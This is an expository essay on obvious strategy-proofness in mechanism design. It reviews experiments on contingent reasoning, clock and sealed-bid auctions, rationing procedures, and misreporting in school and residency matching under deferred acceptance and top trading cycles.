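Some choice rules have no format that makes the dominant strategy obvious. One example is top trading cycles, a procedure for trading objects that people already own. Everyone points to the object they like best, those who form a closed ring swap, and the rest start again. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, but Li shows that no OSP mechanism can produce the same results with three or more people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo own objects A, B and C. Each prefers both of the others' objects to their own, but which one they like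 best is private. Someone has to reveal something first. Say it is Ann, and she likes B best. If she says so, and Ben and Cleo want each other's objects, those two swap and Ann is left with A. If she says she likes C best, and Cleo wants A, Ann gets C, which she prefers to A. The best result of misreporting is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant for her. Ben and Cleo would have the same problem if they went first, so no OSP mechanism can get started.

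### Testing for contingent reasoning

Li's theorem describes someone who cannot reason contingently at all. People are not always that limited, and several experiments measure how well they reason contingently and what keeps them from doing it better.

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review this work and begin with a voting problem devised by Esponda and Vespa. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and a computer draws one. The participant and two computerised voters vote on its colour, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computerised voter always votes red, and the other always votes for the ball's actual colour. The participant's vote matters only if these two disagree, which happens only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even though the ball is more likely to be red. About 15 percent of participants voted blue.

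In a 2014 experiment with a slight variation on this problem, Esponda and Vespa let participants see the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers disagreed, about three quarters voted correctly. When the participants went back to voting without this information, only a fifth did. Most could work out the answer in the case that mattered, but did not think of that case unless they were shown it.

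Pointing out the case in which a choice matters also helps. Esponda and Vespa told some participants that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, and that otherwise the computers' shared choice would stand. The problem and its uncertainty were unchanged, but the share of correct votes rose from 15 to 54 percent. Niederle and Vespa classify the people helped by this wording as failing at contingent thinking, and attribute the errors of the remaining 46 percent partly to other difficulties.

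A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to find the relevant cases in much the same way. When she chooses between bidding 10 dollars and 11, her choice matters only if the highest rival bid lies between the two. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa studied several classic problems in which a choice affects payoffs only in some states, including overbidding in auctions. They found that people departed from theory largely because they chose differently in the full problem than when they were shown only the states that matter.

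Computing payoffs is not the only difficulty. In a problem from Ellsberg, a jar has 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 dollars on yellow or blue, and another pays 10 dollars on red or blue. Blue pays the same under both bets, so one might ignore it and choose between yellow and red. Niederle and Vespa report that 42 percent of participants chose differently when the experimenters set blue aside for them, although participants could see the payoffs both times. They caution that this is a failure of reasoning only if people would want to ignore blue on reflection, which no experiment has yet tested directly.

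Seeing the other votes reduces the number of cases to consider and makes the remaining one certain. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated these two effects in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*. Participants recruited online made offers for a firm that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 points to the seller, and was worth 50% more to the buyer. The seller, a computer, accepted any offer at or above the firm's value to the seller. An offer of 20 buys the firm only when it is worth 20, for a gain of 10. An offer of 120 always succeeds, but it gains 60 if the firm is worth 120 and loses 90 if it is worth 20, for an average loss of 15.

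In another version, both firms existed and the buyer made one offer that went to both. The buyer still had to consider two values but faced no uncertainty, so an offer of 20 always gained 10 and an offer of 120 always lost 30. In a third version, there was one firm and the buyer knew its value. Participants made 25 offers without feedback. In the two-value problems, the lower value was the best offer for the first 20 rounds, and the higher value was best for the last five, when the values were closer together. This change helps identify people who follow a fixed rule such as "always offer the low value".

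| Version of the problem | Share who made the best offer in all of the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| One firm, value unknown | 19.7% |
| Two firms, both values known | 41.5% |
| One firm, value known | 62.6% |

The total gap is 42.9 percentage points. Removing uncertainty while keeping two values closes 21.8 of them, and going from two values to one closes the other 21.1. Uncertainty and the number of cases therefore each account for about half of the difficulty. But uncertainty's share was about 40 percent among people who had first practised with a single known value, and about 70 percent when Martínez-Marquina and colleagues measured the difficulty by the median participant's lost earnings.

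Somebody who enjoys risk might offer 120 on purpose, which would make the uncertain version look harder than it is. The last five rounds provide a check, because in them the higher offer is the better gamble for both cautious and risk-seeking buyers. In those rounds, 48 percent of participants were consistently right under uncertainty, compared with 65 percent when both firms were certain, so the gap persists. Participants also wrote advice for future players and earned money if it proved useful. Just over half of those who faced two certain firms mentioned all four combinations of offer and value, compared with about a quarter of those who faced one uncertain firm.

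Niederle and Vespa conclude from this that many people have trouble considering hypothetical states, not handling two companies. That seems right for the people whom certainty helped, but in the same data, adding the second company caused an equally large loss, and more than a third of participants failed even with one company of known value.

The results of the two-firm version are also hard to explain with Li's theory. Each offer has a single certain result, so the best result of a wrong offer is worse than the worst result of the right one. This makes the right offer obviously dominant, yet 58 percent of participants did not make it consistently. Comparing the worst result of one action with the best result of another removes the need to match cases, but participants still have to work out what each action will lead to.

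### Planning one's own moves

When White can force a win from a chess position, following the winning strategy guarantees a win, and departing from it can't lead to anything better. The winning strategy is therefore obviously dominant, and the game from that position is OSP for White. Yet as Li notes, real players often miss forced wins, even in endgames that computers have solved completely.

An obviously dominant strategy is a complete plan. The player need not predict her opponents, but the definition assumes she knows everything she will do later and what it will lead to. In a clock auction, for example, staying in at 6 dollars is safe for a bidder who values the item at 10 dollars only because she will leave when the price reaches 10.

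Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, relax this assumption. At each of her moves, a player has a planning horizon, the set of her own moves that she can plan for. Her plan passes their test if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of doing something else now. The comparison covers everything that others might do, as in Li, and everything that she might do beyond her horizon. She may make a new plan at her next move.

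The criterion is stricter when the agent can plan fewer moves ahead, so a mechanism that passes with a short horizon also passes with any longer one. If she can plan all her future moves, the criterion is the same as obvious strategy-proofness. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism one-step simple if it passes when she can plan only her current move and the next one, and strongly obviously strategy-proof if it passes when she can plan only her current move.

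The clock auction is one-step simple, meaning that a bidder can follow her dominant strategy by planning only one step ahead at a time. Suppose the price is 6 dollars and rises a dollar at a time. A bidder who values the item at 10 dollars can plan to stay now and leave at 7. At worst she gets 0, which is all she would get by leaving at once, so she stays. At 7 she replaces that plan with one to stay and leave at 8, and she keeps replanning this way until the price reaches 11. She then leaves, because staying can't get her more than 0.

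The clock is generally not strongly obviously strategy-proof (OSP). If the bidder at 6 dollars cannot count on her own later behaviour, neither staying nor leaving is strongly obviously dominant. Staying might end with her winning at 15 and losing 5 dollars, while leaving brings 0 and gives up a possible gain of 4. Taking turns to pick prizes and offering a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price are both strongly OSP, because each person moves once and has nothing to plan. Pycia and Troyan prove that, under their assumptions about preferences, every strongly OSP mechanism is equivalent to one in which participants move in sequence, each at most once, and choose from a menu. Where money changes hands, the menus amount to posted prices. Pycia and Troyan also cite laboratory experiments in which nearly all participants played such mechanisms as predicted.

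Shortening the horizon to one step doesn't limit the designer in single-object auctions, since every personal-clock auction is one-step simple. It does make a difference in settings without money. Pycia and Troyan show that OSP mechanisms in such settings take the form of games called millipede games. Players take turns, and each may "clinch" one of the outcomes on offer and leave, or pass in the hope of something better. In the simplest example, players take turns picking and never pass.

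Other millipede games are much less simple. In one of the paper's examples, two players divide 100 objects. A player whose favourite is object 100 and whose second favourite is object 1 is first offered object 1. Her obviously dominant strategy is to pass. But she may have to wait dozens of moves before she is offered object 100 or can return to object 1, and she has to look that far ahead to see that passing is safe. One-step simplicity excludes games like this one, along with chess. To be one-step simple, a millipede game must guarantee that a player who passes can choose, at her next move, from either everything she has just turned down or everything that was possible but not yet on offer.

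### Degrees of simplicity

Li's obvious strategy-proofness is a yes-or-no property, so a sealed-bid auction with two whole-dollar bids to consider fails it just as one with two hundred does. Linchen Zhang sorts the criteria that followed Li's by how a participant compares the cases and how much of her own future play she plans. Several of these criteria allow her some contingent reasoning.

One of these is partition dominance, proposed by Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin. The participant sorts the possible cases into groups and, within each group, compares the worst result of her strategy with the best result of the alternative. Suppose the 10-dollar bidder puts whole-dollar rival bids below 10 in one group and those of 10 or more in another. She still cannot justify bidding 10 instead of 11, because in the lower group a bid of 10 can earn as little as 1 dollar (if the rival bid is 9), while a bid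 of 11 can earn as much as 10 (if the rival bid is 0). She can justify it if she puts each rival bid from 0 to 9 in its own group. The rival bids of 10 or more can stay together, because against them a bid of 10 always earns 0 and a higher bid never earns more.

Nagel and Saitto rank all strategy-proof mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning a participant needs to recognise her dominant strategy.

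| Criterion | What the participant must be able to do | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock | Picking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | Compare payoffs case by case | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Partition dominance (Zhang and Levin) | Compare worst with best inside each group of cases | Depends on the groups | Passes | Passes |
| Obvious strategy-proofness (Li) | Compare worst with best overall, planning all her own moves | Fails | Passes | Passes |
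| One-step simplicity (Pycia and Troyan) | The same, planning one move ahead | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Strong obvious strategy-proofness (Pycia and Troyan) | The same, planning no later moves | Fails | Generally fails | Passes |
| Ranking by contingent reasoning (Nagel and Saitto) | As much contingent reasoning as the mechanism requires | Some needed | None needed | None needed |

All the criteria below the top row compare a worst case with a best case, and Zhang gives examples where this comparison understates the difficulty and others where it overstates it. A Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution is strongly obviously strategy-proof because it has no other players or chance events, so each way of filling the grid has one certain result. The difficulty is finding the right one among all the possible fillings.

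The opposite error is to rate a game as complex when it seems to need hardly any thought. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is dominant, because raising her number by 1 earns a player 1 more point whatever the other picks. But picking 10 earns her only 10 points if the other picks 0, while picking 0 earns her 200 if the other picks 10, so picking 10 is not obviously dominant. No OSP game produces the same results, and Nagel and Saitto's measure puts this game in the most complex class. Yet a player who compares each number only with the next one up, as Zhang suggests people may do, sees at once that she should pick 10.

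## What makes the ascending clock work?

Li argues that the clock works because a bidder can make the right decision at each price without comparing hypothetical outcomes case by case. But the clocks in his experiment, and in that of Kagel, Harstad and Levin, differed from the sealed-bid auctions in three ways. Bidders watched the price rise until the auction settled, they decided at each price whether to stay, and they knew how many rivals remained. Only the decisions at each price matter in Li's theory. The difference in results between the formats is good evidence for his theory only if the price display and the drop-out information make little difference.

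Drop-out information is the more serious problem because it lets a bidder make her plan depend on rivals' exits. This clock therefore doesn't have the same reduced normal form as the sealed bid, and even someone who plays strategically equivalent games the same way might play these two differently. A bidder who knows exactly what the object is worth to her still has the same dominant strategy, since she learns nothing useful from a rival's exit.

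According to the economist Lixin Ye and co-authors, clocks that show rivals' exits have consistently brought bidders closer to equilibrium than comparable sealed bids, in auctions of one object and of several. But these experiments, which make up much of the earlier evidence for clocks, cannot show which part of the clock was responsible.

### Five formats in Berlin

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, describe an experiment that changes one feature of the auction format at a time. They ran it in Berlin in late 2017, using Li's randomly drawn values, his screens and a translation of his instructions. Each format had 64 to 72 participants, who saw only that format and bid in groups of four. They played ten standard auctions and then ten of Li's plus-X auctions, and every auction counted towards their pay, which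 averaged 24 euros.

Two of the formats, the sealed bid and the clock, came from Li's study, and the other three were new. In the two passive-clock formats, a bidder types in a sealed bid and then watches a price rise on the screen. She drops out automatically when the price reaches her bid, and she cannot intervene. The third new format is a live clock that doesn't show bidders when their rivals drop out.

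| Format | When bidders decide | What the clock shows | Obviously strategy-proof | Same reduced normal form as the sealed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | Once | No clock | No | Yes |
| Passive clock, exits hidden | Once, beforehand | Price | No | Yes |
| Passive clock, exits shown | Once, beforehand | Price and bidders left | No | Yes |
| Live clock, exits hidden | At every price | Price | Yes | Yes |
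| Live clock, exits shown | At every price | Price and bidders left | Yes | No |

The cleanest test of Li's theory compares the passive clock to the live clock with exits hidden. They have the same reduced normal form and nearly the same display, but only the live clock is obviously strategy-proof.

The measure of error was the absolute difference between a bid and the bidder's value, averaged over losing bids. The average had to exclude winning bids because the winner of a live clock auction never reveals how high she would have gone.

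The sealed bid and the live clock with exits shown closely reproduced Li's results. After the first three rounds, the average error on that clock was well below the average error with sealed bids. Adding a passive clock with exits hidden to the sealed bid closed about 50 percent of this gap. Letting people bid live, with exits still hidden, closed another 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Showing live bidders their rivals' exits closed the rest, almost 40 percent.

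Live bidding, the one step that makes the dominant strategy obvious in Li's sense, therefore contributed least. But the shares depend on the order of the steps. Showing exits on the passive clock removed about 25 percent, which leaves roughly another quarter for live bidding. Live bidding helped more when bidders could also see rivals leave, and the definition of obvious strategy-proofness does not explain why.

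The passive clock also changed the direction of the errors. About 40 percent of bids in the sealed-bid auctions eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, while the share stayed below 20 percent in each of the other four formats. By the tenth round, the average error with the passive clock was no longer significantly smaller than with the plain sealed bid. But plain sealed bidders overbid three times as often as they underbid, while bidders who had watched the clock with exits hidden underbid about twice as often as they overbid.

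#### The first few rounds

Li's theory did better in the first round. The average error was 12 to 15 euros in the three sealed-bid formats and 6 to 10 euros on the two live clocks. People underbid severely in all five formats, but much less when they bid live. First-round results were no better with the passive clocks than with the plain sealed bid, so reading about a clock in the instructions did not help.

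The advantage of live bidding was short-lived. Bidders with a passive clock were more accurate in the second round than live bidders had been in the first, and plain sealed bidders matched live bidders' first-round accuracy by the third. A participant with a passive clock sees it run only after she has made her first bid, so her second bid is arguably the one to compare with a live bidder's first. Over the ten standard auctions, live bidding with exits hidden lowered the average error by 2.81 euros when the same rounds were compared. After allowing for the one-round delay, the difference fell to 0.71 euros and was no longer significant. With exits shown, a smaller but significant difference of 1.22 euros remained.

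Live clocks may have done better at first because people had seen rising-price auctions before. In the plus-X auctions, which were new to everyone, live clocks had no advantage even in the first few rounds. But those auctions always came second, after ten rounds of practice with the same format. So live bidding gave experienced bidders no head start in a new auction, but it might still have helped complete beginners.

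The early rounds may matter most for a designer, because people who sell a house or bid for a licence often do so only once. Li's 2017 rerun of the prize game also supports the obviousness explanation. Each new group played only once, compared with ten rounds in the original, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. The groups that submitted ranked lists still missed the predicted result five times as often as those that took turns. However, taking turns changes more than the timing of the decision, since it also shows each person which prizes are left.

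#### Why would it help to see rivals leave?

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch call the effect of drop-out information puzzling because they know of no theory that predicts it. They looked for an explanation in what each bidder had seen in the previous auction. On the live clock with exits shown, people bid about 1.55 euros closer to their values if a rival had left within 2 euros of their own value in that previous auction. The other four formats showed no significant effect of this kind. Perhaps a bidder who sees someone leave near her own limit starts to think about what staying longer would have brought her. They had this idea only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

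They also fitted two statistical models of how bidders might reason. In one, a bidder compares the average payoffs of all possible bids at once. In the other, she starts low and decides at each price whether to go one step higher. The step-by-step model fitted behaviour better in every format with a clock, including the passive ones, and the all-at-once model fitted better only for the plain sealed bid.

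Clocks may reduce overbidding partly because a bidder who moves up step by step has many chances to stop too early by mistake, which offsets the tendency to bid too high. In all five formats, people seemed to learn that bidding below their value was a mistake, but not that bidding above it was. If a bidder with a value of 60 euros has a 1 percent chance of stopping by mistake at each 25-cent step, she will stop early about a third of the time over the 40 steps between 50 and 60 euros.

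The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that live bidders reason case by case. Raising a sealed bid from 60 to 60.25 euros will probably make no difference, because it matters only if a rival's bid lies right at that point. On a live clock that has already passed 60 euros, staying in for the next step is much more likely to win the bidder the auction at a loss. Yet live bidders who had stayed past their values behaved as if the risk were still small, without taking into account how far the price had already risen.

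Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people do not look for a dominant strategy, even one that is obvious in Li's sense, but discover it from feedback, and that how the feedback appears on the screen matters a good deal. This explanation fits the later rounds well but does not account for the first-round advantage of live bidding. Zhang also cites two experiments that suggest live clocks make truthful play easier in a way that does not depend on payoffs. When Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017) changed the payoffs from non-dominant bids in sealed-bid auctions, behaviour changed sharply. McGee and Levin (2019) made similar changes in ascending auctions and found little effect.

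### Learning from other formats

If people learn to bid truthfully from what they see, the lesson should carry over to auctions without a clock. Consistent with this, Harstad found that experience in an ascending auction improves later sealed bids. He also tried a sealed format in which bidders marked each price on a list as acceptable or not, and the highest acceptable price became their bid. Bidders considered each price separately, much as they do with a clock, but they tended to bid too low, their bids varied widely, and the experience prepared them less well for ordinary sealed bidding. Harstad attributed part of what people learned in the ascending auction to considering prices one by one, but most of it to an awareness that overbidding leads to losses.

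Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, found that information about rivals' exits played a similar role when each bidder could win several units of the same good. They compared Vickrey's sealed-bid auction with two rising-price versions, one of which showed rivals' exits. In the rising-price auctions, a bidder says how many units she wants at each price and wins a unit as soon as her rivals' total demand is too low to take it from her. If three units are for sale and her rivals' total demand falls from three to two when the price is 5 dollars, she wins one unit for 5 dollars and the auction continues for the other two.

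Bids were significantly closer to true values when the clock showed exits than when it hid them or when bids were sealed. This is surprising because showing exits weakens the theoretical guarantee. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy when exits are hidden, but when everyone can see them, it is a best response only if the others bid truthfully too, because a rival might react to exits in some strange way. Kagel and Levin suggest in the published version, *Implementing efficient multi-object auction institutions*, that there may be a trade-off between how simple and transparent a mechanism is and how strong its theoretical guarantee is.

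#### A rationing experiment

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) provides the clearest case of an obviously strategy-proof format that did not help. Two people divide 20 units, and each has an ideal amount, or peak. Each earns 20 points minus the distance between her peak and what she gets. Under the uniform rule, each gets 10 if both peaks are at most 10 or both are at least 10. Otherwise, the person whose peak is closer to 10 gets her peak, and the other gets the rest. With peaks of 17 and 5, the second person gets 5 and the first gets 15.

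The 160 participants, at Texas A&M University, knew both peaks and played twelve rounds in one of four formats.

- In the direct format, both reported a peak at the same time.
- In the sequential format, the second person saw the first person's report before choosing.
- In the feedback format, each could watch the other's tentative report change on the screen, but only the final reports counted.
- In the obviously strategy-proof format, both started with 10 and asked to move up one unit, down one unit or not at all. If they asked for opposite directions, the split moved by one unit at a time until one of them stopped it.

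| Format | Pairs that reached the uniform rule's allocation | Participants who acted on their true peak throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.7% | 35.3% |
| Sequential | 53.9% | 34.6% of first movers, 36.8% of second movers |
| Obviously strategy-proof | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| Non-binding feedback | 73.6% | 50.3% |

The obviously strategy-proof format did no better than the direct one, even though people made better individual decisions in it. Two thirds of their moves matched the dominant strategy, compared with about a third of reports in the direct format. But with peaks of 17 and 5, the person who wants 5 has to make six correct decisions in a row. Someone who gets each one right 90 percent of the time gets all six right 53 percent of the time. A single early stop also ends the procedure for both people. In the direct format, many mistakes do no harm. If one person honestly reports a peak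 of 13 and the other has a peak of 3, the second can report anything from 0 to 7 and still get 7.

The results support this explanation. The obviously strategy-proof format reached the uniform rule's split 72 percent of the time when that split was equal and only the first decision mattered. It succeeded only 30 percent of the time when the split was unequal, which took two to seven decisions. The procedure is also one-step simple in Pycia and Troyan's sense, so the failures do not seem to come from having to plan far ahead.

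The feedback format leaves the incentives of the direct format unchanged, as a passive clock does for a sealed bid. Tentative reports predicted final ones well, and 87.5 percent of participants chose a best response to their partner's final report, compared with 71.3 percent in the direct format. More people also reported honestly, which Brown and colleagues explain by the tentative reports participants saw. In 73 percent of cases, the participant's own peak was the only report that would have been best against every report her partner had tentatively chosen, compared with 13 percent for second movers in the sequential format, who saw a single fixed report. By changing their minds, partners in effect showed each other the hypothetical cases that participants in a sealed format have to imagine.

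The result is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Only 24 people used the feedback format, and the sessions with the obviously strategy-proof format took place in 2021, almost four years after the others. Tentative reports may also have helped partners coordinate on a good outcome without necessarily understanding their own best strategy. Still, like the Berlin auctions, the experiment suggests that changing what people see can matter more than making the dominant strategy obvious.

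### Comparing a bid with the next one up

Zhang proposes another reason a clock might help, which concerns the bids people compare. Suppose a bidder values an object at 3.50 dollars. She can bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, and nobody gets the object if the highest bid is tied. Her dominant bid is 4 dollars. To see that 4 is better than 7, she has to work through three cases, because the two bids have different results if the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6. It is easier to compare each bid only with the ones next to it.

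| Change in her bid | The only rival bid for which it matters | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | Gains 3.50 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | Gains 2.50 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | Gains 1.50 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | Gains 0.50 |
| 7 to 6 | 6 | Avoids a loss of 2.50 |
| 6 to 5 | 5 | Avoids a loss of 1.50 |
| 5 to 4 | 4 | Avoids a loss of 0.50 |

Whichever bid she starts with, moving to a better neighbour brings her to 4. In general, let $\theta$ be her value, $b$ her bid and $p$ the highest rival bid. Raising the bid by one dollar changes her payoff by

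$$u(b+1, p) - u(b, p) = \begin{cases} \theta - b & \text{if } p = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

She therefore only needs to know whether her value is above or below her current bid.

Zhang calls a mechanism "local improvement solvable" if moves of this kind always end at a dominant strategy, whatever the starting point. A move counts only if the new strategy is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. So the last strategy in a chain of moves is at least as good in every case as the first. If all chains end at equally good strategies, those strategies must be dominant. But a game can have a dominant strategy that this search misses. If three options in a row pay 1, 0 and 2 dollars, somebody who starts at the first option and looks only at the second will stay at the first and miss the third.

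The two criteria classify the number game from the previous section differently. In that game, each player receives her own number plus 20 times the other player's. It fails Li's test, although players can solve it by comparing neighbours. If each player instead received the plain sum of the two numbers, the game would have an obviously strategy-proof version, in which players take turns raising their numbers by one and cannot resume after stopping. Zhang argues that a player's decision is the same in both games, so a criterion that separates them must be measuring something other than the difficulty of that decision.

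Sudoku is the opposite case. It passes even the strictest test of obviousness, but Zhang's criterion rates it as hard, which matches common experience. Suppose only the complete correct solution earns a prize, and a grid has two wrong digits. Correcting either one alone still earns nothing, so comparing the grid with others that differ in a single cell gives the player no guidance. Of the two criteria, only Zhang's rates both games as one would expect, although Zhang judges their difficulty by intuition and has not tested them on players.

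A live clock could help because at each price a bidder chooses between leaving and staying for one more step, and so compares two neighbouring bids. A sealed bidder submits a single number and may never make that comparison. The passive clock requires no choice from her, but it resolves her bid one price at a time and so draws her attention to the steps. Zhang's account therefore predicts a gain from the passive clock, whereas obvious strategy-proofness predicts none. The account also predicts the delay of about one round, because bidders first see the passive clock after they have bid.

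But learning from feedback also predicts both of these results. A bidder with a value of 60 euros who enters 65 and then watches the clock stop at 63 sees herself win and lose 3 euros. She might bid less next time because she now thinks about prices step by step, or because she has seen overbidding lose money. The passive clock changes both what she compares and how she experiences the result, so the Berlin data cannot separate the two effects. A test would have to prompt the comparison before people received any feedback. Harstad's price list came close to this, and the underbidding it produced is a reason for caution about Zhang's explanation.

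Zhang has proposed an experiment comparing two formats for auctions of several units, neither of which is obviously strategy-proof. In one, bidders would state how many units they want at each price. In the other, they would answer a separate question about each unit. Li's theory predicts no difference between the formats, but Zhang expects the separate questions to work better.

This account leaves some findings unexplained. Seeing rivals leave does not make neighbouring bids easier to compare, yet it made a large difference in Berlin. The rationing procedure had participants take one step at a time, but it led to no better allocations. Zhang also acknowledges that the theory does not predict whether people who make mistakes will bid too much or too little.

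Whether the clock passes Zhang's test also depends on which strategies count as neighbours. Suppose the bidder who values the item at 3.50 dollars plans to leave a live clock at 2 dollars, but would leave only at 6 if she found herself still in. If she changes only her decision at 2, she will stay until 6 and may win at a loss. Changing only her later decisions has no effect, because she will already have left. Neither change alone is an improvement, so she is stuck with her plan to leave at 2. The clock therefore fails the test if neighbours are plans that differ in one decision, and passes only if they are plans with adjacent exit prices.

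### Bidders who want more than money

The sealed bidders may have bid above their values on purpose rather than by mistake, because they enjoyed winning or disliked seeing a rival get a bargain. Economists have used both motives to explain overbidding in second-price auctions.

However, these motives cannot explain why the format matters. If winning is worth an extra dollar to a bidder with a value of 10 dollars, she should bid 11 in a sealed auction and stay until 11 on a clock. If she is spiteful and wants to make her rival pay more, she can do so at the same risk in either format, as long as the clock hides exits. Ehrhart and Ott (2019), in *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*, make the same point about strategically equivalent auctions in general, and add that risk aversion cannot explain differences between them either. The effect of the passive clock is especially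 hard to explain this way, because the clock did not change the possible bids or their consequences, yet overbidding fell by more than half.

Showing exits brought live bids closer to values. One would instead expect it to encourage a spiteful bidder to stay in too long, because when only one rival is left she knows that her own exit will set the price he pays. Neither motive explains why people start out by underbidding, either.

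Evidence from procurement auctions is also at odds with these motives. In these auctions, several sellers compete to supply a buyer, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. A seller who enjoys winning would bid below her cost, and so would a spiteful seller who wanted to reduce the winner's payment. But Ehrhart and Ott found that sellers in sealed-bid auctions asked for more than the good was worth to them, and they report that Bernard (2006) found the same in an earlier experiment.

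Li's prize game was a further check on social motives. The prizes had a fixed total, so nobody could be acting to make the whole group richer or poorer. A generous person might still take the second-best prize to leave the best one for somebody else, but this would affect others in the same way whether she did it by picking in turn or by swapping the top two prizes on a list. People who picked in turn almost never did this, while swapping the top two was the most common mistake on lists. Spite cannot explain the swap, since it leaves a larger prize for a rival.

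Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is a better candidate because its effect can depend on the format. People often ask more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. In a sealed-bid auction, the bidder names a price before anything has happened. In a clock auction, she may gradually start to think of herself as the winner, and what she counts as a loss may shift with the price.

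Ehrhart and Ott tested this in procurement auctions with three sellers, whose goods were lottery tickets of uncertain value. They predicted that sellers would accept less as they got used to the idea of having sold. Average prices fell in the expected order across four formats, from the sealed bid to a descending clock that named the fastest bidder as the current leader. The average price under that clock was 13 percent lower than in the sealed bid. The largest drop came when the clock began to name a leader. Each format had only twelve auctions.

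The same reasoning leads to the wrong prediction for the auctions in Ohio and Berlin, where the bidders were buyers. A buyer who starts to feel that the object is hers should be reluctant to let it go and bid more on a clock than in a sealed auction. But experienced buyers bid more in the sealed auction. Those buyers were also competing for prizes with a fixed money value, and according to Ehrhart and Ott, one should not expect a gap between buying and selling prices when people know exactly what the good is worth.

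## Do matching procedures show the same gap?

Cities usually don't charge for school places, so they can't assign them by raising a price on a clock. Instead, they ask families to rank schools and use a procedure that turns the rankings into assignments. Two such procedures, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, make honest ranking a dominant strategy for students. Applicants still misreport their preferences, even when their careers depend on the result, and often there is no obviously strategy-proof format equivalent to the clock auction.

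### Two procedures and three students

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Each school ranks the students by priority, based on something like distance from home.

| School | First priority | Second priority | Third priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
| Y | Ben | Cleo | Ann |
| Z | Cleo | Ann | Ben |

Ann likes Z best, then Y, then X. Ben and Cleo both like X best, then Z, then Y.

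Deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley introduced in 1962, works in rounds. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. The school then compares the new applicants with the one it is holding, and no place is final until the rejections stop. Here Ann applies to Z, and Ben and Cleo apply to X. X keeps Ben, so Cleo applies to Z, where she has priority over Ann. Z rejects Ann, who applies to Y. Ann ends up at Y, Ben at X and Cleo at Z.

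This result is stable, meaning no student and school would both prefer each other to their current matches. Ann would prefer Z, but Z has a student with higher priority.

In top trading cycles, students swap in rings as owners of objects do, but they trade their top priorities at schools. Ann points to Z, her favourite, and Z points to Cleo, who has first priority there. Cleo points to X and X points to Ann, which closes a ring. Ann therefore gets Z, Cleo gets X, and Ben gets Y, the only place left. Ann and Cleo have their first choices, but the result is not stable, because Ben has his last choice even though he has priority over Cleo at X.

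Ann can't do better than to rank schools honestly in deferred acceptance. If the others keep their rankings, she gets Y with any list that puts Y above X, and X with any other list. No list gets her Z. More generally, a school decides by priority alone, so ranking it first gives her no advantage there. And since no place is final until the end, a rejection from Z doesn't reduce her chance of getting Y.

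The second point fails under immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, in which admissions are final in each round. If Cleo ranked X first, she would lose it to Ben, find that Z had already admitted Ann, and end up at Y, her last choice, so she would do better to rank Z first.

Top trading cycles protects honest students in a different way. Until Ann joins a ring, her choices don't affect which rings form among the others. Any chain of students and schools that leads to her also stays in place until she leaves. So she can wait for her favourite without losing a school she could have had earlier.

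### Misreporting when careers are at stake

New doctors in the United States get their residencies (hospital training posts) through a national clearinghouse that uses a modified version of deferred acceptance. The modified version is not strictly strategy-proof, but in simulations at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants in a year could have gained by misreporting their preferences. The clearinghouse explains this on its website, and many medical schools advise their students.

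Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students from 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. Seventeen percent said their list did not exactly match the order of their true preferences. Only 5 percent said they had chosen the list strategically, and two people thought they had made a mistake. The others often mentioned location or family, so they may have taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the programmes. The 5 percent is therefore the safer estimate of how many misunderstood the procedure.

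Survey answers depend on people's honesty and memory, so as a check, Rees-Jones asked the students how satisfied and happy they expected to be at each of their top four residencies. These forecasts predicted the rankings less well among students who admitted to misreporting, as one would expect if their lists departed from what they wanted.

Direct evidence comes from Israel, where graduate programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and unconditional, and the organisers promised to keep the rankings secret. An applicant who ranked the unfunded version higher, or listed only that version, was therefore almost certainly misreporting their preferences.

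In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, later published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found this in 137 of the 704 lists where it could have occurred (19.5 percent). About half of these applicants left out the funded place, although the website warned anyone who did so, and about half ranked it below the unfunded one. Every email from the matching system had advised them to rank honestly.

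This count includes only one visible kind of misreport, so the true rate may be higher. When the researchers later phoned applicants, 53 of those who answered had made this mistake, but only 29 admitted it, so the residency survey may also understate the problem.

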